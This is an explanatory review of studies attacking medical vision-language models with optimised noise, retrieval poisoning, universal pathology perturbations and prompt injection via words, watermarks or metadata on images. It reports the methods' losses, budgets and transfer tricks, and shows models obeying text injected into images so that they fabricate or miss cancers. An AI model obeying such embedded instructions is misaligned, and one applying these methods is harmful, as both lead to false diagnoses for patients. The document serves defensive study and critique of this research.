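Some of the changes were serious. One model's description of a possible pigmented skin lesion became a suggestion of malignant melanoma, which is a fabricated finding. A brain MRI report that had mentioned a possible tumour instead described a normal scan, omitting the finding.

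MedFocusLeak beat the older attacks on every model. Scores varied widely by image type, averaging 0.93 for MRI and 0.29 for mammograms on BioMedLlama-Vision. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue often fills the frame and leaves little background to alter. The attack also depends on MedSAM finding the diagnostic region correctly.

### How much of the MedFocusLeak score comes from the noise

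The 0.48 in the table is probably an average score. Ghosh and colleagues sometimes call the measure a success rate, but they give no cut-off above which an answer counts as a success, and the scores are not the share of patients whose diagnosis changed. GPT-4 both wrote the false findings that the attack aimed for and judged the answers, and its judging instructions rewarded the same kind of small edit it had made when writing the findings.

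A more important problem is that the researchers didn't score unaltered images as a control. They used the answer to the original image as the reference, but didn't submit that image again to see how much two answers to the same scan differ. Commercial models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next, and some of those differences look like clinical changes ("mild" in one answer, "moderate" in the next). The judge's instructions assigned scores of 0.2 to 0.3 to answers with no meaningful diagnostic change and 0.4 to 0.6 to changes that might be simple rephrasing, so a completely failed attack could still average 0.2 or more. The score also doesn't depend on whether either answer was right, so an attack that happened to correct a wrong answer would count in its favour.

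The paper's ablations removed or weakened one part of the attack at a time, and the lower scores from these tests are hard to distinguish from that floor.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, budget 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.39 |
| Budget 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Budget 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| No attention term | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
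| Image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The image-only version scored 0.26 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.28 on MedVLM-R1, within the range the judge was supposed to give when nothing important had changed. On MedVLM-R1 the text-only version did almost as well as the full attack.

It's not clear what "text" means in the text-only version. The method puts the false wording in the target image that guides the noise, and the evaluation uses the same prompt for the clean and altered scans. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues describe an attack that alters both the image and the text input, and their threat model allows changes to the prompt. If the text-only version altered the prompt, it has the same problem as the altered prompts in Irshad and colleagues' CT study.

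The attack also relied heavily on one substitute model, the largest of the four CLIP encoders. Removing it lowered the score to 0.04 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1, while removing any of the other three lowered the scores by less. Scores as low as 0.03 and 0.04 show that the judge didn't always give a failed attack 0.2 or more, so the floor is uncertain in both directions. A second run on the unaltered scans would have measured it.

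Some of the numbers Ghosh and colleagues report are inconsistent or unexplained. They write that their combined score on GPT-5, which multiplies the judge's score by a measure of image similarity, was 0.408, nearly double the strongest older attack's 0.225. But in their main table an older attack, AttackVLM, scored 0.33 on GPT-5, which makes the improvement about a quarter. In the ultrasound results, the columns for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are labeled "predicted" without explanation. If the team estimated those values instead of measuring them, they should not count as evidence about either model.

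Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also rated 30 altered images of each type on scales from 1 to 5. They gave MedFocusLeak 3.94 for how misleading the changed answers were, against 3.3 and 3.1 for two older attacks, FOA-Attack and M-Attack. These ratings are better evidence of clinical harm than the GPT-4 scores, although the interns, like GPT-4, rated no pairs of answers to the same unaltered scan. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5 for image quality, where 3 meant noticeable noise on a still readable image and 5 meant the altered image looked the same as the original. That average doesn't support Ghosh and colleagues' description of the changes as imperceptible.

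In a smaller test, the models classified 100 chest X-rays, and any wrong class counted as a success. MedFocusLeak's success rate exceeded 90% on BioMedLlama-Vision, but this includes images the model would have got wrong anyway.

### Eighteen cancer cases

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked the medical model MedGemma with and without access to its weights. They used 18 images of cancers confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. With full access, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. To attack without access to the weights, they computed noise on three substitute models (OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP) and tested it on MedGemma and three commercial models.

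The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for samples of 18. They show roughly which true success rates are compatible with each result.

| Target model | Transfer success | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 25–66% |
| MedGemma | 37% | 19–60% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 6–39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 1–26% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Smaller gaps, such as the one between GPT-5 and MedGemma, could easily reverse with another 18 images. The difference on MedGemma between full-access attacks and transferred attacks looks real, because 15 successes in 18 would give a range of 61% to 94%.

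The 37% doesn't match any count out of 18, since 6 of 18 is 33% and 7 of 18 is 39%. It does match 20 of 54, so the team may have counted each image three times, once for each substitute. With 54 independent attempts, GPT-5's range would narrow to between 32% and 58%. But three attacks on the same image probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual uncertainty is somewhere between the two calculations.

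This conference abstract doesn't define a successful attack or give the models' error rates on the unaltered images, so its rates can't be fully interpreted. Those error rates could be large, as Reka Core's was in Clusmann and colleagues' study. Every image contained a cancer, so the test can't show how often noise makes a model report cancer in healthy tissue. Prompt injection produced a different ranking, with MedGemma the least vulnerable at 38% and Claude 4.1 Opus the most at 69%.

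### Noise on the finding instead of the background

Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from MedFocusLeak about where to put the noise. They found that older attacks on photographs transferred poorly between models, partly because much of the noise fell on the background, which different models treat differently. Their method asks GPT-4o for a one-sentence caption and concentrates the noise in the regions the caption describes. On a chest X-ray, that would normally mean altering the lungs.

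The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues tried to push a description away from the truth, while MedFocusLeak steers the background towards a particular false text and adds a term to draw the model's attention to the background. Without the attention term, MedFocusLeak's score fell by 0.09 to 0.21 on the three models in its ablation. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same scans.

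In their one medical test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, spread evenly over four categories (normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity), and asked GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis, a confidence level and a short description. The attack succeeded on 61% of them. In the example they show, the model correctly identified lung opacity on the original X-ray, but on the altered one it diagnosed COVID-19 with high confidence and described "ground-glass opacities" (hazy patches) near the edges of the lungs. A doctor reading this output would see a detailed description that seemed to support the wrong diagnosis.

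The 61% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report GPT-4.1's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues count an attack on a classification task as successful only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, but for the chest X-rays they describe any misdiagnosis as a success. If they applied that looser rule to all 100 images, the attack would have scored 75% against a model guessing at random. They also acknowledge that lung opacity and COVID-19 are difficult to tell apart, so GPT-4.1 may have often confused them before the attack.

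Zhang and colleagues report a perturbation budget of 8/255, but their formula treats it as an average over the image and allows larger changes in regions that match the caption. If those regions covered a quarter of the image evenly, pixels there could change by about 27/255. A study that limits every pixel to 8/255 would therefore test a much weaker attack.

### Misleading the retrieval step

Some report generators look up similar past reports before they write, which gives the attacker another target. In the system that *Medusa* attacked, an encoder called the retriever turns the X-ray into features, and the software finds the five stored reports with the closest features. A VLM then uses those reports to write its answer. If the attacker's noise makes the software fetch five reports of pneumonia, the VLM receives apparent evidence of pneumonia.

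The attack minimises a loss that compares the altered image with several false reports and the true one:

L = −log [ F / (F + T) ]

F is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.07) over the false reports, and T is the same quantity for the true report. Dividing by 0.07 magnifies small differences in similarity. If there is one false report and the image's similarity to the true report is 0.1 higher, T is about four times F and the loss is 1.6. If the noise reverses that gap, the loss falls to 0.2. To help the noise transfer, the attack also penalises changes that affect the substitute models differently, and it refines the noise on substitutes held back from the first stage.

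The test used 100 chest X-rays that the system had consistently classified as normal, and the attacker tried to make it report pneumonia or edema (fluid in the lungs). Because the system had reported no disease on any of these images before the attack, nearly every success was a fabricated finding caused by the noise. MedFocusLeak lacks this control. A language model, DeepSeek, judged whether each report described the disease. It agreed with the majority verdict of three medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports, so judging errors can explain only a few percentage points of the success rate.

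These are the success rates for false pneumonia reports, with LLaVA-Med as the writing model and three different retrievers.

| Budget | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% | 53% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% | 76% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

*Medusa* reports an average success rate above 90% with suitable settings, but the average passes 90% only at 32/255, a change of up to an eighth of the full brightness range, which a radiologist might well see. At 8/255 the attack still produced a false pneumonia report for about three in four healthy patients. Replacing LLaVA-Med with the general model LLaVA made little difference, but the choice of retriever mattered a great deal. An older ensemble attack at 2/255 succeeded 96% of the time against PMC-CLIP but only 4% of the time against MONET.

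The stored reports made the attack easier. For each disease, the collection held 1,000 reports of that disease and 1,000 normal ones, so noise that pushed the features away from "normal" could only push them toward that disease. A hospital's archive covers hundreds of findings, so an attacker aiming for pneumonia might get heart failure or old scars instead. Common input filters lowered *Medusa*'s success rate but didn't stop the attack. Neither of the two models that generated the text is a commercial product.

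### Newer models

The commercial models in these medical tests (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus) all date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Zhang and colleagues included one of these, GPT-5.4, in their tests on everyday photographs. Their attack, which used three CLIP encoders as substitutes, produced a wrong caption for 81.7% of images on GPT-5.4, 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An earlier attack also gave almost the same result on the two OpenAI models, 63.7% and 64.3%. Two years of development had not made OpenAI's models noticeably harder to mislead with noise computed on public encoders.

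Those rates shouldn't be applied directly to scans. CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary web images, so it may approximate how a commercial model processes a photo of a dog better than how it processes a mammogram. A caption can also count as wrong because of any large error, but a false medical report is dangerous only if the error is clinically believable.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist these attacks better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 scored lower than the open general models. If so, newer models might be safer, since reasoning has become standard. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also closed, and their encoders may have little in common with CLIP. That difference alone could explain their lower scores. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running one model on the same altered scans with and without reasoning.

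## One noise pattern for every pathology slide

Pathologists usually diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the slides, and one scan can hold billions of pixels, too many for a vision encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of small images. An attacker who computes separate noise for each image would need thousands of calculations per patient. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern added to every image, so the attacker can compute it once, before the patient's tissue reaches the laboratory.

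### How software turns a slide into an answer

The software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into square patches. In a widely used public collection of colon cancer images, each patch is 224 × 224 pixels and about a tenth of a millimetre across. According to the review *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, one model, HIPT, was trained on about 104 million patches from 10,678 slides, or nearly 10,000 per slide.

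The vision encoder E then processes each patch xᵢ separately, giving features fᵢ = E(xᵢ). The encoder is usually a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on a broad collection of images and reuse for many tasks. A second network, the aggregator, combines the features of all the patches. In a common design it takes a weighted average,

z = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ,

where the weights add up to 1 and the aggregator gives larger ones to the patches that matter more for the answer. A small classifier reads z and outputs a label such as "tumour". In a slide-level VLM, a language model takes the classifier's place.

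If noise shifts the features of 10,000 equally weighted patches in unrelated directions, the shifts mostly cancel, and z moves by about a hundredth of one patch's shift. If one pattern shifts every patch's features by the same amount d, z moves by d. An attacker could also align the shifts by perturbing each patch separately, but would have to compute 10,000 perturbations. Real encoders don't respond identically to every patch, so a universal pattern should move z by something between these two amounts.

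A reusable pattern also lets the attacker work without seeing the patient's scan. Malicious software only has to add a fixed grid of numbers to each patch, without running a model or calculating gradients on the hospital's computer. But every altered image contains the same pattern, so a defender knows what to look for.

### Earlier attacks, one patch at a time

In *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*, Thota, Veerla and colleagues (2024) attacked PLIP, a model that matches pathology images to text. PLIP was trained on 208,414 captioned images, many of them from medical Twitter. The researchers had full access to the model and ran PGD separately on each of 7,180 patches from 50 patients with colorectal cancer. The patches cover nine tissue types, including fat, mucus, muscle and tumour.

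Within ten steps, PLIP gave every patch the wrong label that the researchers had chosen. In two of their nine illustrated examples, it labelled non-tumour tissue as tumour with about 98% confidence. Each is a fabricated finding, though only for one patch. The researchers suggested that an attacker could be an insurer altering results to refuse a claim.

Thota and colleagues report a perturbation budget of 0.3, or about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong should be obvious, yet most of the altered patches scored above 0.9 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. The actual changes were probably smaller, either because the attack's ten steps didn't use the full budget or because the team measured the budget on the encoder's rescaled values.

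Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, included an adversarial test in a benchmark of seven image-text matching models. They changed each image in a single step at budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest budget had little effect, while the larger two lowered accuracy by up to 14% and up to 20%. PLIP, BiomedCLIP and QuiltNet, all trained on images collected online, were more robust than CONCH, which was also trained on hospital data.

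These drops look small compared with PLIP's complete failure in the earlier study, but a single-step attack is usually weaker than PGD. Some of the models also had little accuracy to lose, which can make a model look robust. On a set of stomach images with two labels, where guessing gives 50%, their accuracy before any attack ranged from 47% to 63%.

### How the UCLA team computed its pattern

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) set out to make one pattern that works on any patch and on models the attacker has never seen. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, they computed the pattern with a single encoder, UNI2-h, and 900 patches from the colon collection, 100 for each of the nine tissue types.

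They started with a blank pattern δ and added it to a few patches at a time. For each patch, they compared the encoder's features with and without the pattern using cosine similarity:

cos(f, f′) = (f · f′) / (‖f‖ ‖f′‖)

Here f is the list of features for the original patch and f′ is the list for the altered one. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. At each step the team changed δ to lower this result, then limited every pixel change to at most 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. After ten passes through the 900 patches, they kept the pattern fixed.

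The calculation uses no diagnoses, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether a hospital uses the encoder to find tumours, grade them or predict a mutation. Computing the pattern took about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics card. Using all 100,000 patches in the collection instead of 900 made no clear difference.

Two additions helped the pattern work on models other than UNI2-h. At every step, the team applied the pattern to a random half of the patch, which stopped it from depending on any one area. They also ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the encoder's attention, because different models distribute attention differently. Without these additions, the pattern damaged UNI2-h more and the other models less.

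The team then compared the universal pattern with more specialised noise on UNI2-h, which labelled 97.4% of unaltered test patches correctly. Noise computed separately for each patch reduced accuracy to 0% on those patches but left it at 95.0% on new ones. With one pattern per tissue type, accuracy was 1.4% on the patches used to compute it and 29.8% on new ones. The universal pattern worked as well on new patches, where accuracy was 12.3%, as on those used to compute it, where accuracy was 14.1%. Guessing among the nine labels would give about 11%.

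### How far the damage spread

Wang and colleagues applied the unchanged pattern to six other pathology foundation models, to older networks with a different architecture, and to other tissue collections. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier on features from unaltered patches and measured its accuracy on test patches before and after the attack. The table also includes two VLMs, CONCH and SlideChat.

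| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, colon tissue | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2, colon tissue | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath, colon tissue | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet, lung and colon tissue (LC25000) | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| CSCO, lung and colon tissue (LC25000) | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| CONCH, trained classifier | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| CONCH, image-text matching | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| SlideChat, questions about whole slides | 54.2% | 49.1% |

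On six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), reported a drop of about 20% for all the models, so the largest drop in the published version is much bigger.

As a control, the researchers added random noise with the same limit of 20, and it barely affected any of the models. This noise was weaker on average than the optimised pattern, because they drew its values evenly between −20 and 20, whereas many of the pattern's values are at the limits. Random values of exactly −20 or 20 would have made a fairer comparison, but they probably would not have changed the conclusion, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

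Wang and colleagues argue that the attack could compromise even regulated proprietary systems. Their results support this only indirectly, because the seven main targets were all publicly available research models with similar architectures, and the team trained the classifiers itself.

### The smaller effect on vision-language models

The pattern did much less damage to CONCH than to the pure image encoders. When CONCH had to match a patch to a phrase such as "An image of" followed by the tissue type, its accuracy fell by 9.3 points. Al Majzoub and colleagues found that CONCH's accuracy on one set of tissue images ranged from 40% to 67% across ten ways of phrasing the same labels. The two studies used different tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a badly chosen phrase could reduce accuracy more than this noise does.

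SlideChat answers free-form questions about a whole slide and uses CONCH to encode the patches. For this test the researchers computed a new pattern on CONCH itself, so the attacker had full access to the encoder. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.1 points. The largest reported fall, from 79.3% to 60.6%, was on oestrogen receptor status, which helps doctors decide whether a breast cancer patient should get hormone-blocking treatment. Accuracy on progesterone receptor status fell from 70.4% to 61.2%. These figures don't show whether the errors would deny treatment to patients who need it or give it to patients who don't.

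Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage to individual patches accumulates across the slide instead of averaging out. The receptor results show that some of the damage does affect the model's answers. But an overall drop of 5.1 points is weak evidence of accumulation, especially for a model that already got almost half the questions wrong.

### Noise that doesn't choose a diagnosis

The pattern pushes features away from their original values but not toward any particular target. Wang and colleagues found that the classifier's probabilities spread more evenly over the wrong labels and that the spread differed between models. Many of the resulting errors would be clinically trivial, such as labeling muscle as mucus.

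Untargeted noise could still cause a false cancer diagnosis by accident. For example, a hypothetical slide might have 1,000 patches, all healthy, and a classifier that labels 12.3% of patches correctly, as UNI2-h's does under attack. If the errors fall evenly on the eight wrong labels, the classifier would label about 110 patches as tumour. On a second slide, where 50 of the 1,000 patches are tumour, it would recognise about 6 of them and mislabel about 104 healthy patches as tumour, again 110 in total. Software that reports cancer when it finds a few tumour patches would report it for both patients, while software that requires 150 would miss it in the second.

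Errors probably don't spread so evenly in practice. The team's plots show the altered features in one tight cluster, so a classifier might give most patches the same wrong label. Either way, the software would make similar mistakes on slide after slide, and a laboratory would soon suspect a fault if every slide came back positive. A targeted attack on one patient's slide would be much harder to spot.

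The pattern may also be visible, since its budget of 20/255 is well above the common 8/255. Wang and colleagues call the altered colon patches nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but on the TCGA tissue they write that the pattern "induced clear visual perturbations". The noise often contains dark specks that look like cell nuclei, and its structure follows the grid that the encoder uses to divide a patch. Lowering the budget makes the pattern harder to see but weakens the attack on every model they tested.

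### From worse accuracy to a false or missed cancer

To make a universal pattern cause one particular error, the attacker has to choose the direction of the push. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, had already done this for missed tumours. They trained a classifier to recognise breast tissue patches containing tumour cells, which it did with 89% accuracy, and had full access to it. They then looked for a single pattern that made the classifier's errors as large as possible, summed over many patches:

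δ* = the δ that maximises L(x₁ + δ) + L(x₂ + δ) + … + L(xₙ + δ)

Here L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Foote and colleagues included only tumour patches in this sum. The classifier had two labels, so pushing a tumour patch away from the correct one could only change its label to "no tumour". The pattern made the classifier miss the tumour in 319 of 376 (84.8%) new tumour patches that it had previously labelled correctly. A pathologist recognised tumour about as often in individually altered patches as in the originals.

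An attacker who wanted to fabricate cancer findings could run the same calculation on healthy patches. Because there are nine labels, the attacker would also need to target the tumour label, for example by moving the features of healthy patches towards the average features of tumour patches. Foote and colleagues did not run the test on healthy tissue.

False patch labels must then change the result for the whole slide. A slide counts as cancerous if any part of it contains cancer, so one convincing false tumour patch may be enough to produce a false cancer diagnosis. To make the model miss a cancer, the attacker would normally have to hide every tumour patch.

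In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this difference by altering one randomly chosen patch per slide. They attacked three slide-level foundation models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, with full access to the encoder and aggregator and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The untargeted noise pushed the slide's combined features as far as possible from their original values. In the worst results on lymph node slides, tumour detection accuracy fell from 98.3% to 41.8% for TITAN, from 95.3% to 45.4% for PRISM and from 84.3% to 51.3% for CHIEF. Liu and colleagues describe drops of up to 20%, but their results table contains much larger ones.

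Attacks on healthy slides succeeded more often than attacks on slides with tumour, as expected from the asymmetry. But altering one healthy patch on a cancerous slide sometimes made the model call the whole slide normal, so the aggregator's output evidently didn't depend only on whether at least one patch contained tumour. A single-step attack also did more damage in these tests than two related multi-step methods. This is unusual and may mean that the multi-step attacks were poorly tuned, so stronger attacks may exist. All of this noise was specific to one patch on one slide, so the results don't show that a reusable pattern can produce false cancer findings across slides.

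To attack a report-writing VLM, an attacker could replace the classifier's loss with the loss on a false sentence, such as "invasive carcinoma is present", and sum it over many slides. None of these studies tried that. The SlideChat pattern disrupted the encoder and made some answers wrong, but the team did not choose what the wrong answers would say.

An attacker would also have to align the pattern with the patches. Wang and colleagues added it after cutting the slide into 224 × 224 patches, so every patch received it in the right position. An attacker who altered the stored slide would have to repeat the pattern across billions of pixels and guess where the hospital's software would cut the patches and at what magnification. Testing the pattern after shifting it a few pixels or resizing it would show how much of the attack's effect remains.

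### What the UCLA team tried against its own pattern

Blurring each patch before encoding largely restored accuracy, because the noise consists mostly of fine detail. But the blur also removed fine tissue detail that a pathologist needs, and it failed once the researchers accounted for it when computing the noise. The new pattern survived the blur and lowered the accuracy of all seven foundation models.

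They also tried robustness tokens, extra learned inputs meant to steady an encoder's features. With these tokens, UNI2-h's accuracy under attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and Prov-GigaPath's fell from 48.7% to just under 10%.

A small network trained to spot altered patches did much better, catching 99.66% of them and correctly passing 98.69% of clean ones. But it would still raise about 13 false alarms on an unaltered slide of 1,000 patches, so a laboratory would have to decide how many flagged patches justify rescanning. A pattern optimised to evade the detector, like the one that defeated the blur, would be a harder test.

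## False findings without optimised noise: written words, rare anatomy and poor images

Computing optimised noise takes skill and access to a suitable model, but medical VLMs can also report false findings when someone types words onto the image, the patient has unusual anatomy, or the slide is out of focus. Optimised noise adds to the problem only to the extent that it does something these simpler causes don't.

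### Why words on an image carry so much weight

Many VLMs can read text in images, such as a photographed form or lab result. But the language model cannot reliably distinguish that text from the user's instructions, because it receives both as numbers in the same stream. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) traced where written text enters the language part of five models by comparing each model's internal activity on an image with its activity on a copy that has the text painted out. The difference peaked in the first quarter of the layers in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, and about halfway through in Qwen3-VL. A single direction accounted for up to 72.9% of the variation, so written text seems to shift a model's internal state in a similar way across images.

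A model that can't read is harder to mislead with written words. One image in the benchmark *MediConfusion* (2024) had the correct answer written on it. The commercial models and two general-purpose open models consistently got it right, and none of the medical VLMs did, probably because nobody had trained them to read text. This is only one image, but the result is consistent with Shiroshima and Takemoto's finding that MedGemma was the least vulnerable to prompt injection of the models they tested.

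When a model is given both text and an image, it tends to rely more on the text. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo on 348 cases it had diagnosed correctly from the image alone. Accuracy fell to 27% when the prompt included a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague, and to 6.8% when it included a fictional patient history that pointed to the wrong disease. Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, but luck can't explain a drop that large. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when it paired X-rays with the clinical histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 34%, below chance for every model. Swapping the image and keeping the original text made little difference to most of the models.

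### Missed cancers

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether an instruction hidden in the input could make a model overlook a cancer. They asked four models from 2024 to describe 18 images from patients with laboratory-confirmed cancer. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy of the digestive tract, and stained tissue. They put the instruction to ignore the lesion in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the same conversation, and ran 594 attacks in all. A doctor graded the answers and did not count a miss when a model disclosed that it was ignoring a lesion on instruction.

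| Model | Cancers missed, unaltered input | Cancers missed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack worked on every type of image for which the team reported an average. It raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy and by 61 points for tissue slides. An instruction in an earlier image had less effect than one in the prompt or in the image itself.

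With 18 images, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the rise is large for all four. Even without an attack, when the answer template asked about the spleen, kidneys and pancreas, all four sometimes described organs that the image didn't show.

### Invented tumours and invented bleeding

Because all 18 patients had cancer, that test could only measure omitted findings. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) also measured fabricated findings in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asking ten VLMs whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. On unaltered images the median specificity was 0.59, so a typical model reported a tumour in about 41% of the healthy brains. When the team put a visible radiology report on the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

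Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on the same task in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They tested four VLMs on ten short surgical videos with bleeding and ten without, overlaying a false caption throughout each clip.

| Model | False bleeding: no caption | False bleeding: with caption | Missed bleeding: no caption | Missed bleeding: with caption |
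|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 80% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 3% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 97% | 0% | 58% |

In every model, the caption caused false reports of bleeding at least as often as it caused real bleeding to be missed, although ten clips of each kind are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected, and its answers occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video. Across a wider set of eight surgical tasks, the caption misled the models much more when it stayed on screen than when it appeared only briefly at the start or end.

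### One word on a photograph of a mole

The most extreme result comes from dermatology, in a test of models that were current in April 2026. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, used close-up images of 26 benign moles and 26 invasive melanomas, all diagnosed by tissue examination. They added the wrong diagnosis as one small word in a corner of each image, then asked three models three times whether the lesion was benign or malignant. The results below use the majority of the three answers.

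| Model | Benign moles called malignant: unaltered | With the word | Melanomas called benign: unaltered | With the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

Overall accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were already weak at reading these images, which partly explains the fall. The table shows more clearly that they were simply repeating the written word, so correct words would have raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

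Güler and colleagues call their result an upper bound because the attacker in their design knows each diagnosis and plants the opposite. That caveat matters much less for an attacker who wants false cancer diagnoses than for one who wants as many wrong answers as possible. An attacker could write the word for cancer on every image without knowing any diagnosis, and judging by the table, all the benign moles would be reported as malignant.

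The rest of each answer hardly changed. Average accuracy on the seven other items the models had to estimate, such as the patient's sex and the lesion's size and place on the body, went from 45.9% to 44.3%. A doctor would therefore see a plausible description with one wrong line. The models' self-reported confidence didn't fall either, and GPT-5.4's rose from 72 to 78 out of 100 with the word on the image. Asking again didn't help, because the models gave the same wrong answer every time with the word present, whereas on unaltered images they contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of lesions over three rounds. Putting the word in the image file's metadata, where nobody looking at the picture would see it, worked just as well.

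The sample is small and excludes the darkest skin types, and many of the benign moles were atypical and hard to classify. These limitations are unlikely to explain why the model got 0 of 52 right.

Very few researchers have tried optimised noise on VLMs that read skin images. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) applied single-step noise and PGD to a public set of skin images, but its models only outline lesions and don't name a disease. Ghosh et al. and Shiroshima and Takemoto included some skin images in their tests of VLMs, while Finlayson et al. and Ma et al. attacked only classifiers. None of this work gives how often noise makes a VLM call a benign mole a melanoma.

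### Text that people can hardly see

Clusmann and colleagues also made the instruction faint or tiny. The faint version was dark grey on black, a difference of 17 brightness levels out of 255. By this measure, the words were about as faint as Ghosh and colleagues' optimised noise, which had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers with faint or tiny text as with large, clear text. The Claude models missed fewer with faint text. Claude 3's miss rate fell from 69% to 14%, below its rate on unaltered images, so it probably didn't detect the text at all. Claude 3.5's fell from 58% to 33%, still about twice its normal rate.

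When Akbasli and colleagues used text that they describe as imperceptible to human reviewers, the median rate of falsely reported tumours in healthy brains was 84%, compared with about 41% on clean images and 100% with visible text. In the surgical videos, Zhang and colleagues disguised the false caption as a readout from the equipment, or wrote it in small red letters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then missed the bleeding in 10% of cases with the fake readout and 17% with the red letters, down from 43% with the plain caption. GPT-o4-mini-high missed it in 50% of cases with either the fake readout or the plain caption.

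Making the text less conspicuous usually makes the attack less effective, but how much depends on the model. Newer models may read small print better than older ones, in which case this loss would shrink as models improve. None of these studies tested that directly.

### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides. They circle tumour, note how many lymph nodes contain cancer or add a stage, and the scanner captures all of it. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues measured how common these marks are. At five German pathology departments, 18.1% of slides had pen marks. Two thirds of the marked slides, or roughly one in eight of all slides, had readable text. In the TCGA collection, 11.6% of the slides they screened had marks, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 under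 a different title, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden centre that helped lead it.

The team then added handwritten labels to slides from 42 cases and asked Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o about tumour stage, lymph nodes or mutations. The models were right 84% to 100% of the time when the label was correct, and all three scored 0% when it was wrong. On unlabelled slides, mean accuracy ranged from 31% to 64%, depending on the task.

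A logo alone could mislead the models. The researchers invented a national ovarian cancer centre and a national prostate cancer centre, and put one centre's watermark or the other's on slides of both cancers. The models named the right organ 18% to 43% of the time without a watermark, 90% to 100% with the matching watermark, and 0% to 9% with the wrong one.

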